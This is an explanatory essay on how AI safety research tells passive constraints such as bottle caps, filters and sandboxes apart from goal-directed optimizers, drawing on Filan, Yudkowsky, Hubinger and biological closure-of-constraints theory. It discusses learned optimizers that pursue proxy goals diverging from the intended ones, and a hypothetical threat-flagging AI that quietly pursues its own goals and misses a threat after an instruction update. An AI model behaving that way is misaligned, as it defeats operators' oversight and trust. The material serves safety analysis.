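# Telling passive constraints apart from active optimizers when detecting goal-directed AI

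## Why can a bottle cap or a filter look like an optimizer?

In AI safety research, an optimizer is a system that steers outcomes toward a goal, such as a person looking for the cheapest flight. A passive constraint, such as a wall or a pipe, also affects outcomes, but only by being there. The distinction matters for safety because a system with a goal may find routes to it that its designers never thought of, which a wall will not do. The two are hard to tell apart from the outside because both make some outcomes much more common than they would otherwise be. Theoretical biologists face a version of this problem when they ask how a cell's membrane differs from the machinery that controls the cell. AI researchers have proposed several tests, which differ on what counts as steering.

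The standard example is a bottle cap. A bottle with its cap on holds water far more reliably than one with no cap or a cap with a hole in it, which would let the water evaporate or spill if someone knocked the bottle over. But the cap is a rigid object that pursues no goal. It was designed by somebody who wanted water to stay in bottles. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, published the example in 2018 and credits another researcher, Abram Demski, with the idea.

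Filan was criticizing a plausible definition, under which a system optimizes a function to the extent that the function's value is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or acted randomly. A function here is a rule that gives each outcome a score. For the cap, the score could be the amount of water left in the bottle after a week. The cap easily meets this definition. So does a filter that blocks messages containing certain words, since far fewer of those messages arrive than would without it.

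Filan ascribes definitions of this type to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Caspar Oesterheld, who have both written on how to recognize goals in physical systems. Yudkowsky's version comes with a unit of measurement. In *Optimization*, an essay from 2008, he ranks the possible outcomes by preference, counts those at least as good as the one that occurred, and divides by the number of all outcomes. That gives the chance that a random draw would have done as well. If $n$ outcomes out of $N$ are at least as good, the optimization power in bits is

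$$\log_2 \frac{N}{n}$$

so that 20 bits means hitting a target of about one in a million. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in a thousand of the places the water could end up counts as "still in the bottle". The cap then scores about ten bits. A person who planned carefully and hit a one-in-a-thousand target would also score ten bits, and nothing in the number separates the two.

Changing the point of comparison does not help much. Yudkowsky compares the outcome with a random draw. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review, instead compares it with a default, which is what one expects to happen if one does nothing or takes some standard action. A capped bottle still does better than an uncapped one on that comparison.

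Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, is more careful. If an outcome is common with or without the object, it says little about the object's goals: entropy (roughly, disorder) rises almost everywhere, so nobody should credit a particular object with wanting it to rise. Complicated or oddly specific goals also start out with a low probability. Oesterheld combines these ideas through Bayes' theorem, on which the probability that an object $s$ has the goal $u$ is

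$$P(u \mid s) = \frac{P(s \mid u)\,P(u)}{P(s)}$$

Here $P(u)$ is the plausibility of the goal before anyone looks at the object, and $P(s \mid u)$ is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted $u$ would pick this object. Neither refinement seems to stop the cap from counting as an optimizer. Open bottles do lose their water, "keep the water in" is a very simple goal, and a rational chooser who wanted that would be quite likely to pick a cap.

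### The liver and the bank balance

Yudkowsky could reply with a condition he adds in *Measuring Optimization Power*, also from 2008. He argues that one should speak of optimization only if no better description makes such talk unnecessary. If a coin always lands heads, "the coin always comes up heads" fully describes its behavior, and adding that the coin wants to land heads explains nothing further. Likewise, "a rigid object of a certain shape" is enough to describe the cap.

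Filan grants that this weakens the cap as a counterexample, but the reply makes him uneasy. A system might fall short of its goal in complicated ways that anyone with its source code could predict exactly, and he thinks such a system should surely still count as an optimizer. So he offers his own liver as another case. If the liver vanished or behaved very differently, Filan would die and stop earning money, and his bank balance would be much lower. And given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to think of anything the liver could do that would make him much richer. By the "better than if it were absent" standard, the liver is close to a perfect maximizer of his bank balance.

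The reply that worked for the cap does not work for a liver, because a liver is a complex physical system that is hard to describe at all, let alone in a short mechanical way. Still, it seems plainly wrong to say it is optimizing a bank balance, and much better to say it detoxifies substances, makes proteins and produces chemicals for digestion.

To fix the definition, readers of Filan's post suggested something like choosing, among all the goals that fit, the one that best summarizes the behaviour. This favours health over money as the liver's goal, but the answer depends on who is summarizing. For most people, "it keeps the body healthy" is the shortest adequate description, but a medical scientist already has the concepts to describe the liver's goal as detoxifying, which is just as short and more accurate.

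### Where the optimizing took place

A bottle cap or a liver can appear to have a goal because a person or process optimized it. Yudkowsky gives the example of a Toyota Corolla. Only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of its atoms would make a working car, and its designers had to find one of them. The car is "optimized" in that sense, even though it isn't the best car possible. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea to the bottle cap. A human designer searched through possible tools for one that would hold water in a bottle, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything.

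*Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive* generalises this. When something is very good at bringing about an outcome, predictions about how to reach that outcome may be guiding its behaviour, or an earlier process may have selected the behaviour because it had that result. Often both are true. Anything that predicts its way to a goal came out of a selection process and tends to keep traces of it. The cases are therefore harder to sort than the bottle cap example suggests, because a history of selection is no evidence that prediction is missing.

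Oesterheld's formula deliberately treats "this object has the goal $u$" as equivalent to "whoever chose this object had the goal $u$", so a bottle cap inherits its designer's goal. This may be acceptable for working out whose preferences should count in ethics, which was Oesterheld's aim. But it is a poor fit for someone inspecting a machine, who needs to know whether the machine itself is pursuing the goal.

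Filan's readers also suggested keeping the definition but drawing a weaker conclusion from it. If an object makes some score much higher than it would otherwise be, we would conclude only that the object is downstream of an optimizer for that score. This works well for the bottle cap. Filan objected that it would also put the Earth's crust downstream of something that optimizes the number of Holiday Inns, since there would be no hotels without a crust to build on. It would likewise put the liver downstream of an optimizer for income.

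### A criterion that works before the system runs

Filan's worry was about systems that learn. In machine learning, engineers choose a scoring rule and a learning algorithm instead of writing out a system's behaviour line by line. During training, the algorithm adjusts the system's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine how it behaves, to raise the score. The result is often a neural network, a large mathematical function with many parameters. A policy is the rule by which a system turns what it observes into what it does. The policy is frozen once training has ended and the parameters no longer change. A frozen policy can still give different responses to different inputs, but the rule stays the same.

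Suppose an engineer trains a network by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns reward, and gets a controller that earns a lot of it. Unknown to the engineer, the controller is also optimizing, by choosing actions that score well on a measure that has so far matched the reward. Outside the training environment, the measure and the reward may stop matching, and the controller may then cause outcomes nobody wanted.

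To catch this before deployment, Filan wanted a criterion that someone could check from the algorithm's internal details, ideally by reading the source code without running anything. His example is gradient ascent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that improves a score. One can tell that it optimizes by seeing that each step improves the score a bit. A definition based on prediction does not meet this requirement. If an optimizer is whatever people can only usefully predict by assuming a goal, then nothing is an optimizer to someone who has the source code and can compute the behaviour mechanically.

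In a later review of his own post, Filan wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed such a definition, and that the post had not started a fruitful public conversation about one. Researchers had, however, proposed several definitions. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal search, and Alex Flint, in *The ground of optimization*, by its tendency to reach a few target states despite disturbances. *Defining optimization*, a page on a research wiki, points out that even a formal definition that settles in principle whether a system is optimizing may not give anyone a way to find out in practice.

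### Two errors and what they cost

The faulty definition lets in too much, and Filan later noticed that it also leaves things out. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* borrows a device from moral philosophy. In the original kind of case, Alice decides to shoot Bob and does, unaware that a chip in her brain would have forced her to shoot him if she had decided not to. She still seems responsible, even though she could not have avoided shooting him. In Filan's version, he is playing Go, imagining the results of various moves and choosing the ones that make a win more likely. Without his knowledge, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him and will take over if Filan vanishes or starts playing badly. If Filan vanished, his side would be more likely to win, so by the definition he is not optimizing for a win, even though he is trying to win.

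A reply to the post questions whether the player's real goal is for his side to win. If it were, anything short of letting Shin play would be a failure, so perhaps the player is optimizing for something else, such as winning by himself. But the player does not know that Shin is there. The reply concedes that allowing for such mistakes means taking the player's beliefs into account, and comparing results with and without him does not reveal what he believes.

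The definition therefore leads to both kinds of error possible in a test for optimizers. A false positive is a passive constraint, such as the cap, wrongly classed as an optimizer. A false negative is a real optimizer wrongly classed as a constraint or, like the Go player, missed altogether. A test that classed everything as an optimizer would have no false negatives, so a low rate of one error means little unless the rate of the other is also low.

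False positives mainly waste a safety team's time, because a team that counts every part that shifts the odds as a possible goal-pursuer will end up studying walls and bottle caps. They also make the word "optimizer" less useful. If bottle caps count as optimizers, saying that a model contains one is no longer a warning. The word is already ambiguous. In *Two senses of "optimizer"*, Joar Skalse distinguishes a program that solves a computational optimization problem, such as a solver for linear equations and inequalities, from a system that pushes its environment in a certain direction, as people do. Skalse thinks that people in AI safety often conflate the two.

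A false negative means mistaking a goal-pursuing system for a component. Hubinger and colleagues call one form of this danger unintended optimization. A trained system could end up running a powerful optimization procedure that its programmers didn't intend, and take extreme actions outside its intended job. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) describe a related problem in *Discovering Agents*. When researchers analyze a system on paper, they often just assume which parts are agents, and a wrong assumption can carry over into their safety conclusions.

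*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a hazard analysis that uses methods from systems engineering, gives a hypothetical example of this in a working product. An AI system that flags conversations for possible threats appears to work as expected, but it is deciding for itself which actions to take in pursuit of its own goals. When the operators update its instructions, it does not respond as they predicted and misses a threat. Past good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a system has no goals of its own, since the operators in this example had no reason to look for a problem until the update.

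It would be natural to answer that any part can be faulty and that engineers cope with faulty parts all the time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) helps to show where the comparison breaks down. Let $G_S(\pi)$ be the score that a policy $\pi$ gets on the criterion its designers specified, and $G_H(\pi)$ its score on what they really intended. Suppose the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$ for any available policy. If $\pi_S$ is the best policy by the specified criterion and $\pi_H$ the best by the intended one, then

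$$G_H(\pi_H) \le G_S(\pi_H) + \varepsilon \le G_S(\pi_S) + \varepsilon \le G_H(\pi_S) + 2\varepsilon$$

The first and last steps use the bound on the error, and the middle step holds because $\pi_S$ has the highest specified score. So optimizing the wrong criterion loses at most $2\varepsilon$, a tolerance engineers know how to handle. But this assumes the bound covers every policy, and people have usually measured the error only on tested examples. Optimization can reach policies far from those examples, where the error may be much larger, so better optimization can make the defect worse. Somebody who mistakes the optimizer for a fixed part will probably trust the small error found in testing.

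A correct verdict can also go out of date. In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, Gillen recalls reasoning that language models did not seem to choose actions for their intended outcomes, so people could use them without any danger of misaligned goals. Gillen still considers this more or less correct for those models. The mistake was to expect the same of later models capable of doing research, which Gillen now thinks requires some degree of goal-directedness.

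### Five cases

The bottle cap is an easy case, in that nobody seriously doubts the answer. Five others give a test more to do:

- A fixed word filter compares each message with a list of banned words and blocks any message that contains one. The list stays the same while the filter runs.
- A sandbox is an enclosure that limits what a program can reach, for instance which files it can open or whether it can connect to the internet.
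- A thermostat turns a heater on when the room falls below a set temperature, and off again when the room is warm enough.
- A filter that retunes itself also blocks messages, but it changes its own blocking rule in response to what followed from its earlier decisions, such as the number of unwanted messages that still got through.
- A chess engine with frozen parameters chooses its moves with the help of a trained network. It plays very well, and it learns nothing from the games it plays.

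## What makes something a constraint?

One way to explain why a bottle cap and a word filter are passive is that they affect what happens but stay the same while other things change. Theoretical biologists made this idea precise to separate the parts of an organism that direct flows of matter and energy from the matter and energy that flow. *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* (Montévil and Mossio, 2015) gives the fullest version. It divides what goes on in an organism into processes, in which something changes, gets used up or gets made, and constraints, which influence processes without being changed by them.

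Their definition starts from a process in which $A$ becomes $B$, such as oxygen in the lungs becoming oxygen in the body's cells. An object $C$ is a constraint on this process at a time scale $\tau$ if it meets two conditions:

- (I) At $\tau$, the process goes differently under the influence of $C$ than it would without it, as far as $B$ is concerned.
- (II) At the same $\tau$, the process conserves all the aspects of $C$ that make this difference.

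Condition I concerns what $C$ does, because adding any object changes the scene. A poster on a laboratory wall has no effect on a chemical reaction in the room, so it is not a constraint on the reaction. The effect can also be a change in probabilities. The condition compares what happens with and without $C$, which is the same comparison that made Filan's bottle cap look like an optimizer, except that nobody has to score the outcome.

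Condition II covers only the aspects of a constraint that affect the process. A ramp can fade in the sun and still guide a ball, as long as its slope stays the same. These aspects need only be approximately conserved. Montévil and Mossio compare this to chemists treating protons as permanent, even if protons disintegrate over a very long time.

The time scale of a process depends on its pace and may be much shorter than its total duration. A bacterium with a steady supply of lactose could digest it indefinitely with the help of an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, but the relevant time scale is how long the cell takes to digest a given quantity. Similarly, a message filter may run for years, but its time scale as a constraint is the fraction of a second it spends on each message.

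### From a ramp to a heart

The simplest example is an inclined plane. Mossio, Bich and Moreno, who published an earlier version of the two conditions, point out in *Emergence, Closure and Inter-level Causation in Biological Systems* (2013) that the plane restricts a ball's motion from three dimensions to two. The ball's rolling does not make the plane or keep it in place.

An enzyme is less simple because it changes while it works. It binds to the molecules it acts on and may gain or lose electrons. But by the end of the reaction it is no longer bound and has returned to its initial shape, so it meets condition II over the reaction as a whole. It fails the condition over a shorter period, when it is still bound, and over a much longer one, in which enzymes decay and the cell has to replace them.

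The blood vessels meet condition I because they carry oxygen close to every cell. Without them, it would only diffuse. They meet condition II because their layout stays the same while the oxygen travels. According to *Closure of Constraints and the Individuation of Causal Systems in Biology* (El-Hani, Coutinho and Leite, 2025), about 5.6 litres of blood go round the human body every twenty seconds. The body does grow new vessels, but this takes much longer than one circuit.

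On this account, a constraint never passes matter or energy to the process it acts on. Montévil and Mossio argue that the heart fits this account, even though it seems to give energy to the blood by pumping it, because they distinguish the heart's architecture from its fuel. Before a beat, the heart's muscle cells hold chemical energy. Afterwards, the blood is moving faster and the cells have produced chemical waste. The process is the conversion of chemical energy into motion, and it uses up the cells' fuel. The constraint is the heart's architecture, which includes the structures in its cells that turn chemical energy into force, its overall shape, and the electrical wiring that times the contraction. These parts are nearly unchanged by a beat, and they channel energy that comes from elsewhere.

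They treat ATP, the molecule that carries energy around a cell, in a similar way. A reaction that runs on ATP consumes it, so ATP is not a constraint on that reaction. But over the whole process of carrying energy from the breakdown of sugar to where the cell needs it, ATP ends up as it began, so it counts as a constraint on that process.

The reply is consistent, but it depends on how one describes the process. If $A$ is "blood at rest" and $B$ is "blood in motion", the fuel in the heart muscle helps produce the change, and the heart as a whole fails condition II. It passes only if the fuel is counted as part of the process instead of part of the heart. The same move would work for almost any machine. A computer draws electricity and gives off heat, while its program stays the same and determines what the electricity does. So running on power, or visibly doing work, is no evidence that a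 system lacks constraints.

### Limiting and enabling

Alicia Juarrero, a philosopher who studies human action, argues that some constraints create possibilities as well as closing off options. Most people use "constraint" in the sense of closing off options, and the knee is an example. It lets the lower leg bend backward but not forward, which gives the lower leg less freedom than it would have on its own. If constraints only closed off options, organisms would do less and less as they grew or evolved, but in fact they do more.

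Juarrero's main illustration is language. Some letters are more common than others regardless of context, but a letter's probability also depends on the letters before it. Near the end of an English noun, for example, "a" is very unlikely to follow "tio". These context-dependent constraints restrict which letters are likely to come next, but they also allow 26 letters to form a huge number of words, and those words to form an even larger number of sentences. Juarrero calls such constraints "enabling", and counts catalysts such as enzymes among them.

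Montévil and Mossio think that in many cases a constraint adds no new possibilities over a long time scale, but does make some outcomes achievable over a shorter one. An enzyme, for example, has no effect on the balance equation of a reaction, which counts the atoms that go in and come out. The reaction could happen without the enzyme, but might take centuries. Over a very long period, then, the enzyme only favours one of several outcomes that were already possible. Within the lifetime of a cell, it makes achievable something that would otherwise almost never happen. Mossio and colleagues make the same point about blood vessels. Oxygen could in principle reach every cell fast enough without them, but this is extremely unlikely.

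This works well for chemistry but less well for Juarrero's letters. In one sense the rules of English only speed up the process, since random typing would eventually produce every English sentence. But nobody could use the random letters to communicate, however long they waited. Juarrero attributes the new abilities to the larger system that the constraints create, and time scale alone doesn't seem to explain them.

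For telling constraints from optimizers, though, the two views have the same consequence. Opening up options is no sign of a goal. A bottle cap limits where the water can go, and so enables someone to carry the bottle in a bag. A sandbox keeps a program away from most of the files on a computer, and so enables people to run software they do not trust. One can describe either object by what it rules out or by what it makes achievable, and the choice of description doesn't make it more or less passive. (The word has another use in this literature. El-Hani and colleagues call a constraint "enabling" when another constraint depends on it, as an enzyme depends on the ribosomes, the structures in a cell that build proteins.)

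### Constraints that make decisions

The biologists took much of this from the physicist Howard Pattee, who wanted to know how physical laws could allow anything like a decision. In *Physical Problems of Decision-Making Constraints*, Pattee (1973) observes that some constraints permanently remove degrees of freedom, the independent ways a system can move or change. Others, which Pattee calls "decision-making constraints", leave several alternatives open and supply a rule for which of them happens.

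A decision in this sense needs a lower level of description, where all the alternatives are physically possible, and an upper level, where the rule makes some of them impossible or at least improbable. A single set of rules cannot describe both levels, because the same event would then be both possible and impossible. Pattee suggests the enzyme as an elementary case, since it "decides" whether a molecule fits its binding site. He warns that this is only a mental picture, because chemists measure rates and concentrations and never observe a single enzyme interacting with a single molecule.

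An inclined plane is a constraint that permanently removes options. A fixed word filter seems to be a decision-making constraint, because any message could either get through or be blocked, and the list of banned words determines which. "It chooses between alternatives" is therefore a weak test for an optimizer, since a word list and an enzyme both pass it without needing a goal.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, classed both goal-directed and passive things as "boundary conditions". The laws of physics hold inside a machine but leave open how its parts are shaped, and the shape harnesses the laws to serve a purpose. *Life's Irreducible Structure* (1968) gives the examples of a saucepan, which bounds the soup cooking in it, and a chess player's strategy, which bounds the player's moves within the rules of the game. Polanyi distinguishes the two by what interests us, which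 is the soup in the first case and the strategy in the second. He adds that a shift of attention can sometimes turn one type into the other. The chess example shows that a strategy for winning fits naturally under the description of a constraint, but a classification that depends on the observer's interest cannot settle whether a machine has a goal.

How a boundary works is a separate matter from how it came about. In *Downward Causation*, Juarrero says that Polanyi gave a good account of how boundaries work but assumed that something outside a system must always set them. Juarrero argues that some chemical reactions set their own boundaries, because one of their products is needed to make more of itself, and the resulting loop creates the conditions in which a larger pattern forms. Similarly, how the bottle cap works is separate from the search its designer carried out.

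### Why an optimizer can also be a constraint

Montévil and Mossio wrote their definition for organisms. They do not apply it to software, so doing so is an inference from their work. "Constraint" describes the role something plays in relation to a process and a time scale. This matters for detecting optimizers because the two conditions allow an optimizer, or the part of it that does the steering, to play that role.

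The chess engine with frozen parameters is the clearest example. If the process is a single move, $A$ is the position before the move and $B$ is the position after it. The parameters meet condition I because the engine would often move differently with different ones. They also meet condition II because the move doesn't change them, and the same is true of every move in the game. Yet if the engine chooses moves by searching possible continuations for one that leads to a win, it is an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which is based on internal search.

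The engine's temporary memory fills with candidate moves while it works out its reply. The engine can still count as a constraint if it clears that memory afterwards, just as an enzyme can even though it spends part of a reaction bound to another molecule.

Training is a different process. It changes the parameters to improve their score, so they fail condition II, while the learning algorithm and the scoring rule stay the same. Montévil and Mossio describe a close parallel in the cell. Ribosomes build an enzyme by following a strand of messenger RNA, a working copy of a genetic instruction, and neither the ribosomes nor the strand gets used up. The enzyme is a product while the cell is building it and a constraint on another reaction once it is finished. Likewise, an engine that trained between games would stay the same during each game but be quite different by the end of the season.

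Pattee argues that a DNA molecule is a message only if there is a complete set of molecules to read it. Similarly, parameters stored on a disk have no influence on any game until a program runs them. Until then, they fail condition I and are not a constraint on play.

Optimizers and constraints also overlap outside chess engines, because steering toward a goal usually requires something that lasts as long as the steering does. A person looking for the cheapest flight wants a low price throughout the search. If that preference changed with every fare, the search would make no progress. Juarrero's theory of action is based on a similar idea. In that theory, an intention persists throughout the act and keeps changing which movements are likely, rather than setting off a movement and then ending, which is why Juarrero classes it as a constraint. Juarrero's later book, *Context Changes Everything*,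 again rejects the belief that only forceful impacts are causes.

A thing that stays unchanged while it acts is therefore not necessarily passive. Dismissing a system as "just a fixed component" because its parameters are frozen can miss an optimizer, since a strong chess engine can be as fixed as a word list. Nor does change show that a thing has a goal. Water slowly clogs a paper filter, changing the pores that do the filtering, so the filter fails condition II over some hours, yet nobody would conclude that it has a goal. Adding a clause about whether the thing changes therefore cannot repair Filan's faulty definition, which looked only at the difference a thing makes.

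### Does the definition cover too much?

The category of constraints includes ramps, hearts, word lists and the parameters of chess engines, so it may seem too broad to be useful. Mossio and colleagues respond to a similar objection to their definition of emergence, which counts every chemical bond as emergent. They accept the "irrelevant or obvious cases" to keep their account consistent. They do not make this argument about constraints, but it could apply there too, and it would be weak if the definition of a constraint excluded nothing.

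This definition excludes many things. The sugar that a cell burns is not a constraint, because the cell uses it up, even though it influences what the cell does. A poster on the laboratory wall is excluded because it has no influence on the reaction, although it lasts through it. Montévil and Mossio also exclude the water cycle, because clouds, rain and rivers are each only material for the next stage. The constraints on the cycle, such as the shape of the ground, lie outside it.

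The definition also turns a vague claim into one that people can check. Anyone who says that a safeguard is fixed has to say which of its aspects are fixed, during which process and for how long. The filter that retunes itself keeps the same blocking rule while it handles a single message, so on that timescale it is as much a constraint as the fixed word list, and an inspector who watched both for a few seconds could not tell them apart. Over a week, the messages that get through alter the filter's rule, while the word list stays the same.

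Approximation is where this can go wrong. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a filter raises its threshold for blocking by one part in ten thousand with every message. Over one message the change is negligible, and it would be reasonable to call the threshold conserved. After ten thousand messages the threshold is about 2.7 times as high, since

$$1.0001^{10000} \approx 2.72$$

and the filter may be letting through most of what it once stopped. Montévil and Mossio allow approximations only where there is a proper justification for them, and what justifies one at the scale of a message does not carry over to the scale of a month.

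When something fails condition II on a longer timescale, we can also ask what changed it and what constrained that process. The learning algorithm changes the engine's parameters, a person occasionally edits the word list, and an enzyme is changed by other parts of the same cell, which themselves need enzymes. In organisms this dependence is circular. Montévil and Mossio call this arrangement closure of constraints, and they hold that a constraint has a function only as part of such a closure.

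## Does an optimizer have to maintain itself?

A cell replaces its own worn-out parts, while a cracked bottle cap stays cracked until somebody replaces it. Some theoretical biologists and philosophers think this difference explains where goals come from, and that a system has goals of its own only if it produces and maintains itself. As a test for optimizers, self-maintenance would rule out bottle caps, ramps and word lists, but it would also rule out chess engines, which cannot repair themselves.

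### How constraints depend on one another

The idea starts from a relation between two constraints, which are things that change how a process goes while staying unchanged by it. According to Montévil and Mossio, a constraint $C_1$ depends on another constraint $C_2$ if $C_2$ constrains a process that produces or repairs $C_1$:

$$A_2 \xrightarrow{\;C_2\;} C_1 \qquad\qquad A_1 \xrightarrow{\;C_1\;} B_1$$

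$C_1$ is the product of the first process and a constraint on the second. For example, an enzyme depends on the ribosomes that build it and on the messenger RNA they translate. The first process has to produce the aspects of $C_1$ that let it constrain the second, so painting a ramp would not count.

Dependence can be direct or indirect. After ribosomes link an enzyme's building blocks together, other proteins help it take its final shape. The shape therefore depends directly on those proteins and only indirectly on the messenger RNA, although the number of enzymes the cell makes depends directly on the RNA.

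A set of constraints is closed if each member depends directly on at least one other member and at least one other member depends on it. Montévil and Mossio add that the set must not split into two separate closed sets, since otherwise two unrelated organisms could count as one system. In their abstract example of five constraints, only three form a closed set, because they depend on one another in a loop. The fourth helps to produce a member of the loop but does not depend on the loop, and the fifth depends on the loop but does not help to produce any of its members. An organism's constraints can be closed in this sense even though it takes in food, gives off waste and relies on surroundings it did not make.

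Closure always spans several time scales. Let $\tau_s(C_i)$ be the time scale on which $C_i$ works as a constraint, and $\tau_d(C_i)$ the one on which some other constraint helps to produce it. In a simple loop, each constraint comes into being on the time scale on which its neighbour works. The two lists of time scales therefore contain the same numbers, and

$$\sum_i \big(\tau_s(C_i) - \tau_d(C_i)\big) = 0$$

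Unless all the time scales are equal, some constraints must work faster than the cell makes them, and others more slowly. Cells produce the enzyme alkaline phosphatase fairly quickly, for example, but it constrains the slow hardening of bone. An inspector who watches a system on only one time scale will therefore miss its closure.

Building and repairing things also takes energy. The chemist Peter Atkins described work as a constrained release of energy. When fuel burns in the open, its energy spreads out. When it burns inside a cylinder, the walls leave the hot gas only one way to expand, so the gas pushes a piston. The walls are constraints that somebody made in a factory. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman built on Atkins's idea by describing a work-constraint cycle, in which some of the work goes into making the constraints. A cell's enzymes and membranes channel energy from food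 into work that builds new enzymes and membranes, which then channel the next supply of energy.

In *What Makes Biological Organisation Teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2014) use closure to explain how an organism can have a purpose without a designer. An organism helps bring about the conditions under which it exists, so its existence depends on the effects of what it does. They identify its basic goal with maintaining those conditions, which connects closure to the search for optimizers.

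### Ramps, flames and whirlpools

An inclined plane falls well short of closure, because the rolling ball does nothing to maintain it.

A candle flame is harder to classify. Its heat vaporises the wax and draws in fresh air, so the flame helps create the conditions it needs to keep burning. Whirlpools persist in a similar way, as do Bénard cells, the regular rolling patterns that form in a thin layer of liquid heated from below. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, argue that all three lack autonomy. They have order, but they do not produce and repair the constraints that sustain it, such as the candle's wick or the hot plate under the liquid.

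On some interpretations, however, the rolling pattern itself guides the particles that make it up and so helps to keep itself going, which would make it a constraint that maintains itself. Mossio and Bich left the question open. Bich (2024), in *Organisational teleology 2.0*, counts this as a weakness of the earlier theory and argues for excluding such patterns because a whirlpool has at most one constraint, so it has no division of labour and no part of it could control another. Montévil and Mossio's definition seems to give the same result, since every member of a closed set must depend on some *other* member.

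The verdict on flames is therefore fairly secure, but it depends on the details of the definition. If the only requirement were that a thing helps to keep itself going, a flame would meet it.

### A leak that nobody can seal

Garson (2017), in *Against Organizational Functions*, objects that theories of this kind count too many things as functions. According to these theories of what the parts of organisms are for, the heart's function is to pump blood because pumping nourishes the body's cells, including the heart's own, and so helps keep the heart in existence.

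Garson takes a counterexample from the philosopher Christopher Boorse. A hose in a laboratory springs a leak, and the gas knocks out any scientist who tries to seal it. The leak persists because the gas knocks people out, but knocking people out is not the leak's function. Obesity raises the same problem. It can make people less active, which makes the obesity worse, but nobody thinks obesity is *for* keeping people inactive.

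Defenders of the theory had already added conditions to exclude such cases. Gerhard Schlosser required a system to have several ways of keeping itself going, depending on the circumstances. The mimic octopus meets this condition because it can pass for a flatfish, a lionfish or a sea snake, whereas the leak can only emit gas. *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) rules out the flame by requiring differentiation, which means that different parts help to maintain the whole in different ways.

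Garson replies that panic disorder meets both conditions. Somebody feels lightheaded in a yoga posture, mistakes this for the start of a heart attack and panics. Afterwards they watch their body more closely, so they notice more sensations to misread. They also avoid the posture, so they never find out that it was harmless. The beliefs, the vigilance and the avoidance each contribute to the next attack in a different way. Yet psychologists and doctors describe panic disorder as a dysfunction. Peter McLaughlin proposes that a function must also benefit the system. Garson thinks this only moves the problem, because somebody would then have to explain, without appealing to values, what makes a thing capable of benefiting.

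Closure of constraints handles the gas leak better than Garson's summary of the theory suggests. The hole guides the gas, so it is a constraint, but the gas doesn't make or repair the hole. The gas only stops people from closing it. The example also has no second constraint to complete a loop.

Panic disorder is a harder case. One reply is that it is a cycle of events, like the water cycle, with no constraints that rebuild one another. This is true of the attacks themselves, but a false belief about yoga can last through an attack and make it worse, which is what a constraint does. Another reply uses Montévil and Mossio's rule that only the largest closed system counts, not any subsystem inside it, so the disorder doesn't count separately from the body it occurs in. Garson objects that a similar restriction, to whole organisms, would spoil a theory meant to cover ecosystems too. Montévil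 and Mossio's rule avoids this objection because it does not mention organisms. But it applies only to constraints that belong to the larger loop, and nothing in the body seems to depend on the panic, so under a literal reading of the definition the disorder may be closer to a parasite than to an organ.

Closure can also be read as a tool for building models, in which case counterexamples matter less. Montévil and Mossio call their account very general and schematic, and say that any actual description of closure in an organism will be partial. They offer it as a contribution from which biologists might later develop models. On this reading, objecting that closure fits a panic disorder is a little like objecting that no real surface is frictionless. Closure should instead be judged by whether it helps biologists decide what to measure and what to hold fixed. This seems a fair defence of closure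 in biology, but it drops the claim that closure can classify every object, and closure would have to do that to be useful to someone checking whether a machine is an optimizer.

Garson's own test is closer to what an inspector needs. He accepts that the parts of a tumour have functions because cancer cells vary and undergo selection, and so develop new ways to evade the immune system and treatment. He would be inclined to attribute functions to the parts of panic disorder too if it developed resistance to therapies it had never been exposed to, but not merely because it persists.

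### What the test gets right and wrong

Closure works well as a test for optimizers in the passive cases. Holding water in a bottle does nothing to maintain the cap, which a person has to replace when it wears out. Similarly, blocking a message does nothing to maintain the list of banned words, which a person has to edit.

Closure also helps with Filan's liver, which counted as a maximizer of his bank balance under a cruder definition. The liver keeps the blood in the state that the heart and brain need, and they in turn keep blood flowing to the liver. That loop includes detoxifying the blood but not money. However, this answer depends on drawing the boundary at the skin. People buy food with money, so drawing it around a household would bring the bank balance into the loop.

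The closure test fails on the chess engine. The engine does not make its chips or generate its electricity, and it would not restore its parameters if somebody deleted some of them. Yet it may search through thousands of continuations for one that wins, which makes it an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. The closure test puts it in the same class as the word list, which is a false negative if the aim is to find systems that steer outcomes toward a goal.

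An engine that trains on its own games still does not fully maintain itself. Its current parameters determine which games it plays, and those games help to produce its later parameters, so there is a real dependence between constraints. But the games do not help to produce the learning algorithm, the scoring rule or the hardware, which all come from outside the engine.

A commercial engine also stays in existence because of what it does. It wins, so customers pay, and the owners keep the servers running. A popular bottle cap design stays in production for the same sort of reason, so this kind of feedback cannot be enough. Montévil and Mossio discuss a comparable case, a group in which some members hunt and others cook. The members depend on one another, but Montévil and Mossio suppose that the dependence on the hunters is indirect, because other processes come between the hunt and the upkeep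 of anyone's body. They therefore treat the members as separate closed systems that benefit one another. An engine and its owners are even less alike than the hunters and cooks, because only the owners are closed systems.

The test can also err in the other direction. In *Life as Plasmas*, Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) study clouds of dust in a plasma, a gas whose atoms have lost or gained electrons. The grains can form helical strings that channel the flow of charged particles, and that flow creates the attraction that holds the grains together. If the flow stops, the strings fall apart at once. In the laboratory, the voltage and the gas come from outside, but Hinrichs and colleagues still conclude that the dust meets all their conditions for minimal physical autonomy. They do not claim that it is alive.

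If they are right, and if self-maintenance were enough to make something an optimizer, the dust would be one, although it is hard to say what it steers toward apart from its own persistence. One could restrict the test to richer kinds of self-maintenance. Hinrichs and colleagues adopt the philosopher Mark Bickhard's distinction between a candle flame, which keeps itself burning but cannot look for better conditions, and a bacterium, which senses where food is and changes direction. But these two differ in how they respond to their surroundings, and a machine can respond to its surroundings without building itself.

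### Whose goal is it?

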